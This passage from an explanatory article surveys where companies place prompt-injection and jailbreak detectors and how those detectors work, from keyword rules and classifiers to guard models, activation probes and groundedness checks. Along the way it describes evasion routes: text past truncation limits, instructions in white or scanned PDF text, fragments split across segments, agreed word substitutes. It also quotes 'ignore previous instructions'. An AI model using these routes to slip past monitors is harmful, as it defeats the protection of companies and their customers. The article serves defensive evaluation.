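A network proxy can cover more applications, but it has to be able to read the traffic. A browser encrypts what it sends to a chatbot's website, so the proxy has to decrypt each message, inspect it and encrypt it again, which is called TLS inspection after the encryption standard. The company also has to install a program on its employees' devices to send the traffic to the proxy. Microsoft introduced its version of this proxy as Prompt Shield and made it generally available in 2026 as Prompt Injection Protection. Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), which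 tracks changes to Microsoft's instructions, shows that the August 28 version still called for both TLS inspection and the program on employees' devices.

In the preview documentation, Microsoft promised that Prompt Shield "works across any device, browser, or application". The prerequisites further down the page included a Windows machine registered with the company. The same page listed other limits:

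- It supported text but not files.
- It couldn't handle Gemini, Google's chatbot, because of the way Gemini encodes its requests.
- It truncated prompts longer than 10,000 characters. If this applied only to the copy being scanned, an attacker could have put the instruction after the cut.
- Once traffic exceeded a rate limit, it blocked further requests.

The general release came with a separate filter that stops staff from uploading sensitive files to unapproved AI services. Microsoft is also previewing a way to cover devices without the installed program, although customers still have to direct those devices' traffic to the proxy. Another preview checks network traffic for unauthorised servers that use MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. This could reveal an agent that an employee has set up without permission, which is more than most network checks reveal about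 agents.

The proxy might catch the garage's instruction if a claims handler pasted the invoice's text into ChatGPT, but not if the insurer's own assistant fetched the invoice from a mailbox on a server, because that text never crosses the connection between the employee and the chatbot. Microsoft's *Protect enterprise generative AI applications with Prompt Shield (Preview)* says the product relies on the company's jailbreak detection, which suggests that it was always aimed mainly at what users type.

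### In front of the customer chatbot

The insurer can't install software on its customers' phones, but all their messages must reach its website. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, can check the messages just before they arrive, using a product called AI Security for Apps (formerly Firewall for AI).

Radwan and Deschamps's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes an earlier version of the firewall. Cloudflare sent each message to several detectors at once, including Llama Guard, and attached their results to the request. Customers wrote rules to log or block messages based on those results. If a detector hadn't finished after two seconds, the system went ahead with the results it had, so a slow check could let an attack through. Microsoft's proxy, by contrast, blocks requests that exceed its rate limit. An insurer may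 well prefer Cloudflare's approach for a public chatbot, since customers who wait too long will leave, but it should know which approach its product takes.

The detector also has to find the message inside the request, and applications put it in different places. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that the product recognises the formats of the main AI companies and scans the whole request if the format is unfamiliar. Scanning the whole request is more cautious, but it causes false alarms. For example, a customer's name in a form field, which the model may never read, can look like a leak of personal data.

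Cloudflare has information about the sender that a detector inside the chatbot usually lacks, and some of it can indicate intent that isn't clear from the text alone. For example, a suspicious message is more likely to be malicious if it comes from an address that has been probing the insurer's login page.

The network edge is a poor place to catch the umbrella error. Radwan and Deschamps described inspecting answers as a future plan, and Cloudflare's August 2026 documentation, *AI Security for Apps*, still introduces the product in terms of threats in prompts. The early version also recorded only the detectors' results, not the messages. This protects customers' privacy, but the insurer cannot use those records to check whether a flag was right.

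### Behind the application

An API gateway is a server through which a company's applications send their requests to models. The application has usually added the system prompt and retrieved passages before a request reaches the gateway, so a detector there can examine the full prompt. If an agent has used a tool, the tool's result normally passes through the gateway as part of the next prompt.

One such gateway, Bifrost, can send text to Model Armor and enforce the result. Chatbots usually stream their answers in pieces, and Bifrost doesn't check the individual pieces. With any such check, a company can either hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or let customers start reading text that the detector may later reject.

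Code inside the application can be more precise than a proxy, because the developer knows where each piece of text came from. Microsoft has a separate product for developers, also called Prompt Shields, with a feature that distinguishes trusted from untrusted input. The insurer's developers could mark every incoming email as untrusted, whereas a proxy that receives the same text in one long request would have to infer which parts came from an email.

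Developers can also call Model Armor directly. It returns a verdict, and the application or service that called it has to do the blocking, although Google Cloud describes Model Armor itself as blocking prompts. If the insurer's developers forget to write that step, or check the customer's question but not the retrieved passages, Model Armor will protect very little, even if it correctly classifies everything it receives.

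Model Armor can extract and screen the text of a PDF. If a garage hid an instruction in white text on a PDF invoice, Model Armor would probably extract it with the rest, since colour doesn't affect text extraction. But Model Armor doesn't screen images embedded in files. If the garage instead printed the invoice with the instruction in tiny letters and scanned it, the page would be an image, and a model that can read images might follow the unscreened instruction.

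### After the conversation

AI vendors also supply logs of their business customers' conversations, which existing DLP tools can search. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) describes logs that include chats, uploaded files and projects from Claude Enterprise. OpenAI offers a similar time-stamped record for ChatGPT Enterprise. Because the vendor collects these records on its own servers, they should include what employees type on their personal phones if they are signed in to the company account.

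The logs can also cover agents better than a browser check does. According to Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, OpenAI's logs contain the tool calls made by its coding agent, Codex, as well as queries to connected applications and their results. They don't cover applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API. Anthropic's compliance interface also provides no prompts or answers from the Claude Platform, its service for developers. An insurer that built its chatbot on either service would have to keep its own logs.

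Logs can't prevent harm, because by the time a company finds a problem in them, the employee has read the answer, and if the model was an agent, it may have sent an email. The company can then delete the conversation from ChatGPT Enterprise, though OpenAI may keep the data internally for up to 30 days.

Who wrote the application largely determines how many of the six places are available. The insurer's developers can add checks anywhere in a chatbot they built themselves. If the insurer bought its employee assistant as a finished product, the assistant retrieves mail and calls tools on the vendor's servers, where the insurer can't install a detector. For the garage's invoice, the insurer would then depend on the vendor's built-in checks and on logs it can read afterwards.

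## How do detectors recognise jailbreaks and injected instructions?

A detector will probably use one of five main methods, wherever a company installs it. The table lists them from simplest to most complex.

| Method | What it reads | What it computes | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | The text itself | Whether a listed phrase or pattern occurs | Match or no match | Misses new wording and flags quotations |
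| Small text classifier | A few hundred words at a time | One score for each label | A probability | Overreacts to words that are common in attacks |
| Guard model | A written policy and the conversation | The likeliest next word of a safety verdict | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category | Misses attacks on harmless-looking subjects |
| General-purpose judge | Any instruction and any text | The likeliest answer to the instruction | Whatever the instruction asks for | Changes its verdict when the instruction is reworded |
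| Activation probe | Numbers from inside the protected model | A weighted sum | A probability | Weakens on text unlike its training data |

Different jailbreaks show different signs that a detector could look for. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) sorts 13 techniques into three families. Some disguise the words of a request, for instance with a code or a rare language, some use a story or a claim of authority to make the request seem acceptable, and some bury it among harmless requests. A detector that looks for odd spelling may miss a jailbreak that relies on a story.

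### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest detector uses rules that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", or for patterns that also allow a few words in between. The software can first remove odd spacing and decode Base64, so that simple disguises don't prevent a match. Rules are fast, and staff can see which one matched. They also suit anything with an exact form, such as Unicode characters that are invisible on screen. A rule can find every one of these in an invoice that looks normal to a claims handler.

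A list of phrases has the weaknesses already seen with the security team's bulletin: it flags harmless quotations and misses reworded attacks.

A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so it needs no list. It can catch attacks that end in machine-generated gibberish, but most jailbreaks are fluent. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter on six kinds of jailbreak. It stopped 38% of the gibberish attacks and none of the others.

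### A small classifier, step by step

A small classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes one with 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with billions in chatbots. The classifier can't write text and only labels a prompt "benign" or "malicious". Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives the result for a harmless sample prompt, "Hello, world!", which the classifier processes as follows.

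1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here they are roughly "Hello", the comma, "world" and the exclamation mark. It adds a marker at each end.
2. The classifier turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each list according to the other tokens, so "ignore" can end up with different numbers in "ignore the typo" and "ignore your instructions".
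3. A final layer multiplies the numbers for the opening marker by weights learned in training and adds them up, once for each label. This gives two raw scores. Meta doesn't publish them for this prompt, so suppose they are *b* = 3.4 for benign and *m* = −3.5 for malicious.
4. The softmax formula turns the two scores into a probability:

   P(malicious) = exp(*m*) / (exp(*b*) + exp(*m*))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The calculation is 0.030 / (29.964 + 0.030), or 0.001.
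5. The software compares 0.001 with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the prompt passes.

The result of 0.001 matches the one Meta reports. It depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, so 10 and 3.1 would give the same result. Meta's other sample, a command to ignore the model's instructions followed by an unsafe request, scores 1.000. The threshold of 0.5 is a common starting point (it is the default in Mozilla.ai's documentation for another small detector, *harm guard*), but a company can change it.

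Attacks are much rarer in an insurer's traffic than in the training data, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten prompts with that score are attacks.

Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at once, or about a page of English. Meta advises splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* describes software that then takes the highest score of any segment. This stops an attacker from hiding one bad sentence in a long report, but it also makes a long harmless report more likely to cause a false alarm. If each segment independently had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a 20-segment report would have an 18% chance. Splitting an instruction between segments could also hide it, unless the segments overlap.

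Meta defines a prompt as "malicious" only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack would work. The novelist who asks for a poison recipe with doses should therefore get a low score, and the security tester who uses a standard jailbreak should get a high one.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A classifier trained on attacks and harmless text learns whatever features separate the two. If "ignore" appears mainly in the attacks, the classifier can learn to flag text for that word alone. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) demonstrated this with a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. A popular open-source detector from ProtectAI put nearly all its weight on the word "ignore" and flagged the question as an injection.

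To measure the problem, Li and Liu identified words that appear much more often in attacks than in ordinary prompts. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand. All four open-source detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

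Li and Liu first trained their own detector, now called PIGuard, on about 61,000 harmless examples and 16,000 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and trained the detector again.

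This is a good way to find a detector's recurring errors without guessing which words cause them. PIGuard did much better than the other open-source detectors on the 339 test sentences, but the test favours it somewhat because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and its extra training sentences, with one to three trigger words in each. Sentences from real customers may be harder.

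An insurer's claims correspondence contains many phrases that resemble injected instructions, such as the routine "Please disregard our previous letter". A classifier that has seen such wording only in attacks will probably flag it. Meta recommends further training on examples from the application where the detector will run, which for the insurer should include letters like this one.

### Is the text addressing the model?

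Users are supposed to give the model instructions, so a detector checking a user's message has to look for attempts to override the application's rules. "Answer in one sentence" is a normal request from a customer, but it would be odd in a garage's invoice, which isn't written for a language model to follow. When checking a document like this, a detector can look for any text addressed to the model.

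Microsoft's Prompt Shields, in the version for developers on its Azure cloud service, has one mode for jailbreaks and another for injected instructions. The application submits the user's message in one field and any documents in another, and gets a separate yes-or-no verdict for each item. In the message, the service looks for signs such as an attempt to change the system's rules, a role-play that removes them, or a fake stretch of conversation. In a document, it looks for instructions that a third party has embedded. If the insurer's developers put the invoice in the field for the user's message, the service checks it for a jailbreak instead of for embedded instructions.

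The code in *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's model card for the first Prompt Guard, shows how one classifier can detect both jailbreaks and injected instructions. The classifier labelled text as benign, jailbreak or injection, and the injection label covered any out-of-place command to a model, even a polite one. The code scored a user's message by its jailbreak probability alone, but scored outside text by the sum of the jailbreak and injection probabilities, which made the check stricter. Scored as outside text, a tool's report that a user had logged in successfully got 0.02. A report that instead contained an instruction to send the user to a particular website to reset a password got 0.97.

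The stricter check is hard to get right. Documents often contain instructions meant for people, such as "return this form by Friday" for a customer. A classifier has to identify who each instruction is for, often from a short passage without its context. Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

The change matters for the invoice because a line asking any AI reader to end its summary with "marmalade" doesn't explicitly override anything. Under Meta's current definition, Prompt Guard 2 should let it through. Another small classifier, *prompt guard oss small*, isn't designed to detect malicious instructions in documents, emails or tool output at all, according to its card. An insurer buying a detector for its employee assistant should ask whether it is designed to catch instructions in such content, since the assistant reads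 strangers' emails all day.

### Guard models that read a policy

Guard models are usually much larger than these classifiers, and they read a description of what counts as unsafe along with the text. Llama Guard 4, the current version of Meta's guard model, has 12 billion parameters. Its input contains a list of hazard categories, such as violent crimes and privacy violations, followed by the conversation. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply.

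Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some companies would allow and others wouldn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is more flexible, because OpenAI trained it to apply whatever policy the company writes and to reason about it before giving a verdict. The insurer could write a rule against helping customers invent a claim and try it the same afternoon, without retraining the model. The policy still has to be clear. If it doesn't mention fiction, the model may not treat the crime novelist as the insurer intended.

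A one-word verdict doesn't show how close the decision was, but the company can calculate a score from the model's token probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a forum question by ctdfuji, quotes Meta's method, which is to take the probability of the first token, turn it into a probability of "unsafe" and apply a threshold. In *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat*, a user called jaimebellver does this by applying softmax to the raw scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens.

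Suppose the novelist asks which poisons a Victorian doctor might have missed, and the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.70 and "unsafe" 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Softmax over the two tokens excludes that 0.10, so the unsafe score is 0.20 / (0.70 + 0.20), or about 0.22. The model would write "safe", but a company with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the question.

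Guard models judge subject matter, so they can miss an attack that has a harmless subject. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. This is about what one would expect, since an injected instruction may be a request to forward an email, which doesn't belong to any hazard category.

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which is trained to argue for the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then for the most plausible harmful reading, and then to compare them. It also returns the phrases behind an "unsafe" verdict. This should suit prompts like the novelist's, where a detector can easily settle on one reading too soon. However, it delays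 the verdict, because the model has to write all three passages first. The reasoning can also look convincing without being the real basis of the decision, so the paper tested whether the verdicts depended on the quoted phrases, and found that they did.

### General-purpose judges and SelfGrader

A general-purpose language model used as a judge needs no special training, so it is easy to set up and change, and it can use broad knowledge that a small classifier lacks. But it is usually slower, and because it reads the suspicious text, an instruction hidden there can steer it too.

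The wording of the judge's instruction also matters a great deal. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the instruction and tested each on about 10,000 prompts. The detection rate for indirect injection ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that reached 93% asked the model to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set, which would make it useless for the insurer's mail. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, a judge's published score depends partly on the instruction used. This applies to BELLS-O too, where Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same instruction.

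SelfGrader is designed to get a steadier answer from an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. They use softmax to turn its raw scores for all 101 number tokens into probabilities, then take the weighted average as the grade instead of the number the model would write. If the model gives 10 a probability of 70%, 15 a probability of 20% and 20 a probability of 10%, the grade is 7 + 3 + 2 = 12.

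SelfGrader then asks the opposite question, how benign the prompt is, and combines the two grades:

final score = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (100 − benign grade)

With a malicious grade of 12 and a benign grade of 90, the final score is 6 + 5 = 11. The default threshold is the midpoint, 50, so the prompt passes.

The detector needs both questions. When the model was asked only whether a prompt was malicious, the false positive rate rose from 1.91% to 29.26%. When it was asked only whether the prompt was benign, 48.47% of attacks got past the detector, compared with 2.51% for the full method. The model also needs graded sample prompts to show it what a 20 or an 80 looks like. When Zhang and colleagues removed the samples, 70.27% of attacks got through.

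SelfGrader needs no training, but it needs the raw scores for the number tokens. A company that runs an open model can read these scores. Many commercial services return probabilities for only a few tokens or none, so an insurer that uses one of these services may be unable to use the method.

### Reading the model's internal activations

The methods so far all examine text. A probe instead examines the activations of the protected model, which are the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads and writes. The model produces these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

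P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *c*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *c* is a constant. This is the softmax formula for two labels, with the total in place of the difference between their scores.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

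A single token can produce an outlier score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens in training. They also stopped penalising the probe during training for treating the opening of a conversation as harmless when the harm came later. Both changes improved detection.

Fomin's results show how a probe can look better than it is. The study combined 18 collections of prompts, some made up entirely of attacks and some entirely of harmless text such as office emails. A probe can do well on such data by recognising which collection a prompt came from. For example, it might learn that anything laid out like an office email is safe, and could then miss attacks emailed to an assistant.

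To check for this, Fomin repeatedly trained probes on all but one of the collections and tested them on the one left out. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912 on unfamiliar collections. Results on individual collections could be far worse. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the injections in one set hidden in tool output, though a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, but the finding is easier to believe because it counts against the study's own method. The problem probably affects text classifiers too, since their developers often train and test them on the same public collections.

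Probes also need access to the model's internals. If the insurer rents its model through an API, only the vendor can install a probe. Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the rented one and probing that instead, though this gives up part of the cost advantage.

### Training data written from rules

All the trained detectors need examples of both attacks and harmless text, but real attacks are scarce and soon go out of date. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of attacks and harmless text, injections it generated itself, and prompts from people trying to fool earlier versions. Anthropic generated most of its examples from a written set of rules.

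Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call these rules a constitution. It lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and putting them into known jailbreak styles, so the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. The researchers add ordinary harmless prompts and train one classifier for inputs and another for answers, which the next section covers. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples.

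The input classifier works like a guard model. It receives the whole dialogue in a template and flags it if any turn so far, from the user or the AI, requests or provides information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons. It also flags the dialogue if the user has tried to teach the AI a cipher or a private language, regardless of what is encoded, because the classifier that checks answers might be unable to read a coded one.

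The harmless rules improved detection by more than 40% because they allowed a lower threshold. A classifier trained without innocent questions about chemistry gives many of them high scores. To keep false alarms within the agreed limit, the researchers then have to raise the threshold, and the classifier misses real attacks that score below it. Training on harmless examples lowers the scores of innocent questions, so the researchers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

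Some of the "harmless" categories are alarming, such as running a Ponzi scheme. They are included because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons, and without them it would learn to flag anything sinister. An insurer would need a separate detector for fraud.

Harmless training examples can resemble attacks too closely. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent new attacks and harmless counterparts, but left this data out of a later version because many of the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they obscured the distinction the classifier was meant to learn.

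### Judging the exchange as a whole

Anthropic's original design used one classifier to check the input and another to check the answer without seeing the input. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this gap by scattering fragments of a request through a long, innocent-looking text for the model to put back together, or by getting the model to replace sensitive words in its answer with agreed substitutes. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the detector also has the user's message defining the phrase.

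The replacement checks the answer together with everything before it and updates its assessment as the model writes. It can also catch fragments that seemed harmless in the prompt, because they often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

In tests with people paid to break the defences, the old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but with only two failures the difference could easily be luck. The two systems also protected different models. The stronger argument for the new design is that a detector can't decode an agreed substitute without seeing the agreement.

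Reading everything together increased the computation needed for the checks by about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced it by running a probe on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final score combines the raw scores of both, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. An oversensitive probe is also acceptable, because its false alarms lead only to a second check. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation for the whole system at about 1%.

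The insurer can't buy this system separately, because Anthropic runs it around its own models. It also targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not flag an insulting limerick about a claims adjuster.

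## How are harmful, biased and incorrect answers caught?

A classifier can usually recognise a dangerous or abusive answer from the question and answer together. A false answer can read exactly like a true one, so a checker also needs a source to compare it with. Bias is even harder to detect, because a biased answer can be polite and reasonable, and the company may find it only by comparing thousands of answers. A product that detects one of these problems well may not check for the others.

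### Sorting answers by type of harm

Output moderation means checking a model's answers for dangerous or abusive content. The detector compares each answer with a list of harm categories, like the one that Llama Guard reads. Waibl and colleagues drew up a list of 11 for their benchmark:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harm to minors
- harmful manipulation
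- hate speech
- illegal activities
- integrity and quality
- physical harm
- privacy
- self-harm
- sexual content

They wrote their own list because some existing lists had more than 50 categories, and others had several for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment. An insurer would want categories that match how it responds to a flag, because a customer who mentions suicide needs a very different reply from one who wants help faking a burglary, though both should be flagged.

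The detector should read the question and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifier does. In one of Waibl and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much cold medicine it would take not to wake up, and the model replies with doses. The answer alone isn't enough to judge by, because a similar list could be a sensible reply to a nurse who asks what counts as an overdose. The question alone isn't enough either, because the model may have refused. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that determines whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, whether the model refused and whether the context was innocent. It then applies the company's policy, expressed as logical rules, to those findings.

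Harm classifiers don't check facts. Waibl and colleagues didn't verify the doses in their examples, since a filter is meant to recognise intent and type of content. This makes sense for self-harm, where a wrong dose is no more acceptable than a right one. But it means the chatbot's answer about the lost umbrella would probably pass the filter.

### A second chance to catch a jailbreak

Answers should be easier to judge than jailbreak prompts. A user can disguise a request as a story or write it in Base64, but the answer normally has to contain the harmful information to be useful.

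*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer check adds to a prompt check. The system compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. If the prompt passes, the system compares the model's answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. The researchers tested the answer check only on jailbreaks that had drawn an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak built-in protection.

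| Detector | Jailbreaks missed in the prompt | Share of those caught in the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |

Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, GuardrailAgent's prompt check would stop 863. Its answer check would then catch about 22 of the remaining 137, and about 115 would get through. The answer check therefore raises the share of jailbreaks stopped by only about two percentage points.

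The most likely reason for this disappointing result is that both checks look for similarities to past attacks, so an unusual jailbreak can defeat both. AutoDefense, another system in the test, reads only answers and caught 47.3% of the whole set, but that set included the easy cases, so the figure doesn't show that AutoDefense would do better on the 137. A company might gain more by combining a prompt check and an answer check that work differently, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier, but Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

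Some of their numbers should also be read with caution, because some of the gains are small and two of the figures are slightly inconsistent. They count a jailbreak as caught if the detector flags either the prompt or the answer, so adding the answer check can't lower the total. Yet Llama Guard's detection rate on GPT-3.5 is 69.4% from prompts alone and 69.1% overall.

The answer check is more useful for improving the prompt check. When it catches a jailbreak that the prompt check missed, GuardrailAgent adds the prompt to its collection. In a test that started with an empty collection, the prompt check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. The method worked best on attacks that reuse a template, and much less well on attacks where another language model rewrites every prompt.

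GuardrailAgent takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check an answer, which is slow for a customer chatbot. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%.

For an insurer, the stronger reason to check answers is that many bad ones follow perfectly ordinary questions, which no prompt check should flag.

### Hold the answer back or check it as it streams?

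Besides holding back the whole answer, a company can have the detector check the text as the model writes it and cut the answer off when it finds a problem, or release the answer a sentence or two at a time.

Checking an answer while it streams works fairly well for dangerous content, since a recipe for poison usually becomes recognisable before it is complete, though the user may already have read the first half. It works much less well for factual claims, because later words can change whether a claim is correct. For example, "You can get a full refund" may be wrong until the answer adds "if you cancel within 14 days". A detector that judges too early will flag correct answers, but waiting lets customers read incorrect ones before they are caught.

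The insurer's answers about refunds are only a few sentences long, so holding them back until the check finishes would add little delay. If the model is an agent, the company should also hold any action until then, because a sent email is harder to take back than text on a screen.

### Testing each claim against the source

*Deepchecks* (2026), a paper on a commercial product, describes a typical groundedness check. The software splits an answer into factual statements and finds the passages in the source documents most relevant to each one. It then scores how well the passages support each statement and combines the scores.

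Suppose the insurer's policy booklet says that customers can cancel within 14 days of purchase for a full refund if they haven't travelled or made a claim, and that there is no refund after 14 days. A customer who bought a policy 20 days ago, and hasn't travelled or claimed, asks whether it's too late to get the money back. The chatbot says no, because refunds are available for 30 days, and adds three correct details. A groundedness check might score the answer like this (the scores are invented):

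| Claim in the answer | What the booklet says | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can cancel for a full refund within 30 days | 14 days | 0.04 |
| They can cancel by phone or online | The same | 0.98 |
| The refund goes to the card they paid with | The same | 0.97 |
| They must not have travelled or made a claim | The same | 0.95 |

The average is 0.735, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.7. The lowest score is 0.04, which would fail almost any threshold. Researchers generally judge an answer by its worst part. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), for example, one unsupported passage makes the whole answer count as unsupported. This is the right rule for the insurer, since three correct sentences don't help a customer who relies on the wrong one. However, it gives a long answer more chances to cause a false alarm.

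A claim can also be ungrounded without contradicting the source. If the chatbot adds that refunds usually arrive within five days, and the booklet doesn't mention timing, the claim is ungrounded even if it's true.

### Amazon's grounding check

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a groundedness check in Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer supplies the source, the question and the answer. The check scores how well the answer is grounded in the source and how relevant it is to the question, and blocks the answer if either score is below a threshold set by the customer.

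Matching words isn't enough to tell whether an answer is grounded in its source. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's document gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but a chatbot gives it as the card's transaction charge, so the answer is ungrounded.

The default version, Classic, marks an answer down for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The insurer's chatbot would need the Standard version, which allows both. The two versions can score the same answer differently, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. The relevance check passes a whole answer if any part of it is relevant, so it needs the full answer before it can mark it irrelevant. A chatbot that streams can therefore show a customer an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it.

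According to the documentation, text labelled as a grounding source skips Bedrock's other filters by default, including the one that looks for prompt attacks. If the insurer's developers submit the garage's invoice as the source for a summary, that filter won't search it for planted instructions unless they add a second label. The grounding check won't make up for this, because a summary that repeats the invoice's hidden text, such as a statement that the insurer has already approved payment, is still faithful to its source.

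### Results on natural errors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers that three language models gave to questions with source documents. People labelled every sentence, and 35% of the 3,224 answers were unfaithful to the source. The best detector overall was a general-purpose judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written instruction. It caught 82.1% of the unfaithful answers, and 60.1% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about three in ten of the faithful answers.

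Detectors score far better on deliberate errors than on natural ones. In an older test, a detector trained on wrong answers that a language model had written on request caught 99.3% of such answers, with almost no false alarms. The same kind of detector caught 77.2% of natural errors, and only 58.1% of its flags were correct. An insurer should ask any vendor which kind of error was used to measure its detector's accuracy.

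The judge and the trained detector both did worse on long sources. The judge's F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, fell from 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Sending the checker a few relevant paragraphs instead of the whole policy booklet should therefore help.

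*HalluGuard* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, and MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4%.

Newer judges would probably do better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024. But the task is also hard for people. Even after training, a single human annotator in Chen and colleagues' study was right only about 77% of the time.

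### Faithful to the wrong document

The source document can be wrong. Suppose the insurer cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the chatbot's search still finds the old booklet. If the chatbot answers 30 days, the check gives it a high score because the answer matches the old booklet. If it answers 14 days, the check flags the correct answer as a contradiction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their definition covers consistency with the retrieved text and assumes that the text is accurate. Retrieving both booklets might not help, because AWS's check combines all the sources it receives and the old booklet could still support the wrong answer. The effective remedy is to remove old documents from the search index on the day the rules change. Otherwise, the insurer may have to honour the old refund period, as the Air Canada ruling suggests.

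### Turning the refund rule into logic

AWS also sells a stricter check, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes. It converts a company's document into logical rules in advance, and a person can correct them before use. The insurer's refund policy would become something like this:

- If days since purchase ≤ 14 and not travelled and not claimed, then full refund.
- If days since purchase > 14, then no full refund.

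When the chatbot tells the customer that a refund is still possible after 20 days, the check works as follows.

1. Several language models separately translate the conversation into the same terms. The facts are 20 days, not travelled and not claimed. The claim is "full refund".
2. The software compares the translations. By default, if the models disagree, it reports that the text is ambiguous.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, combines the facts with the rules. The second rule excludes a refund after 20 days, so the result is "invalid", and the software returns the rule that the answer broke.

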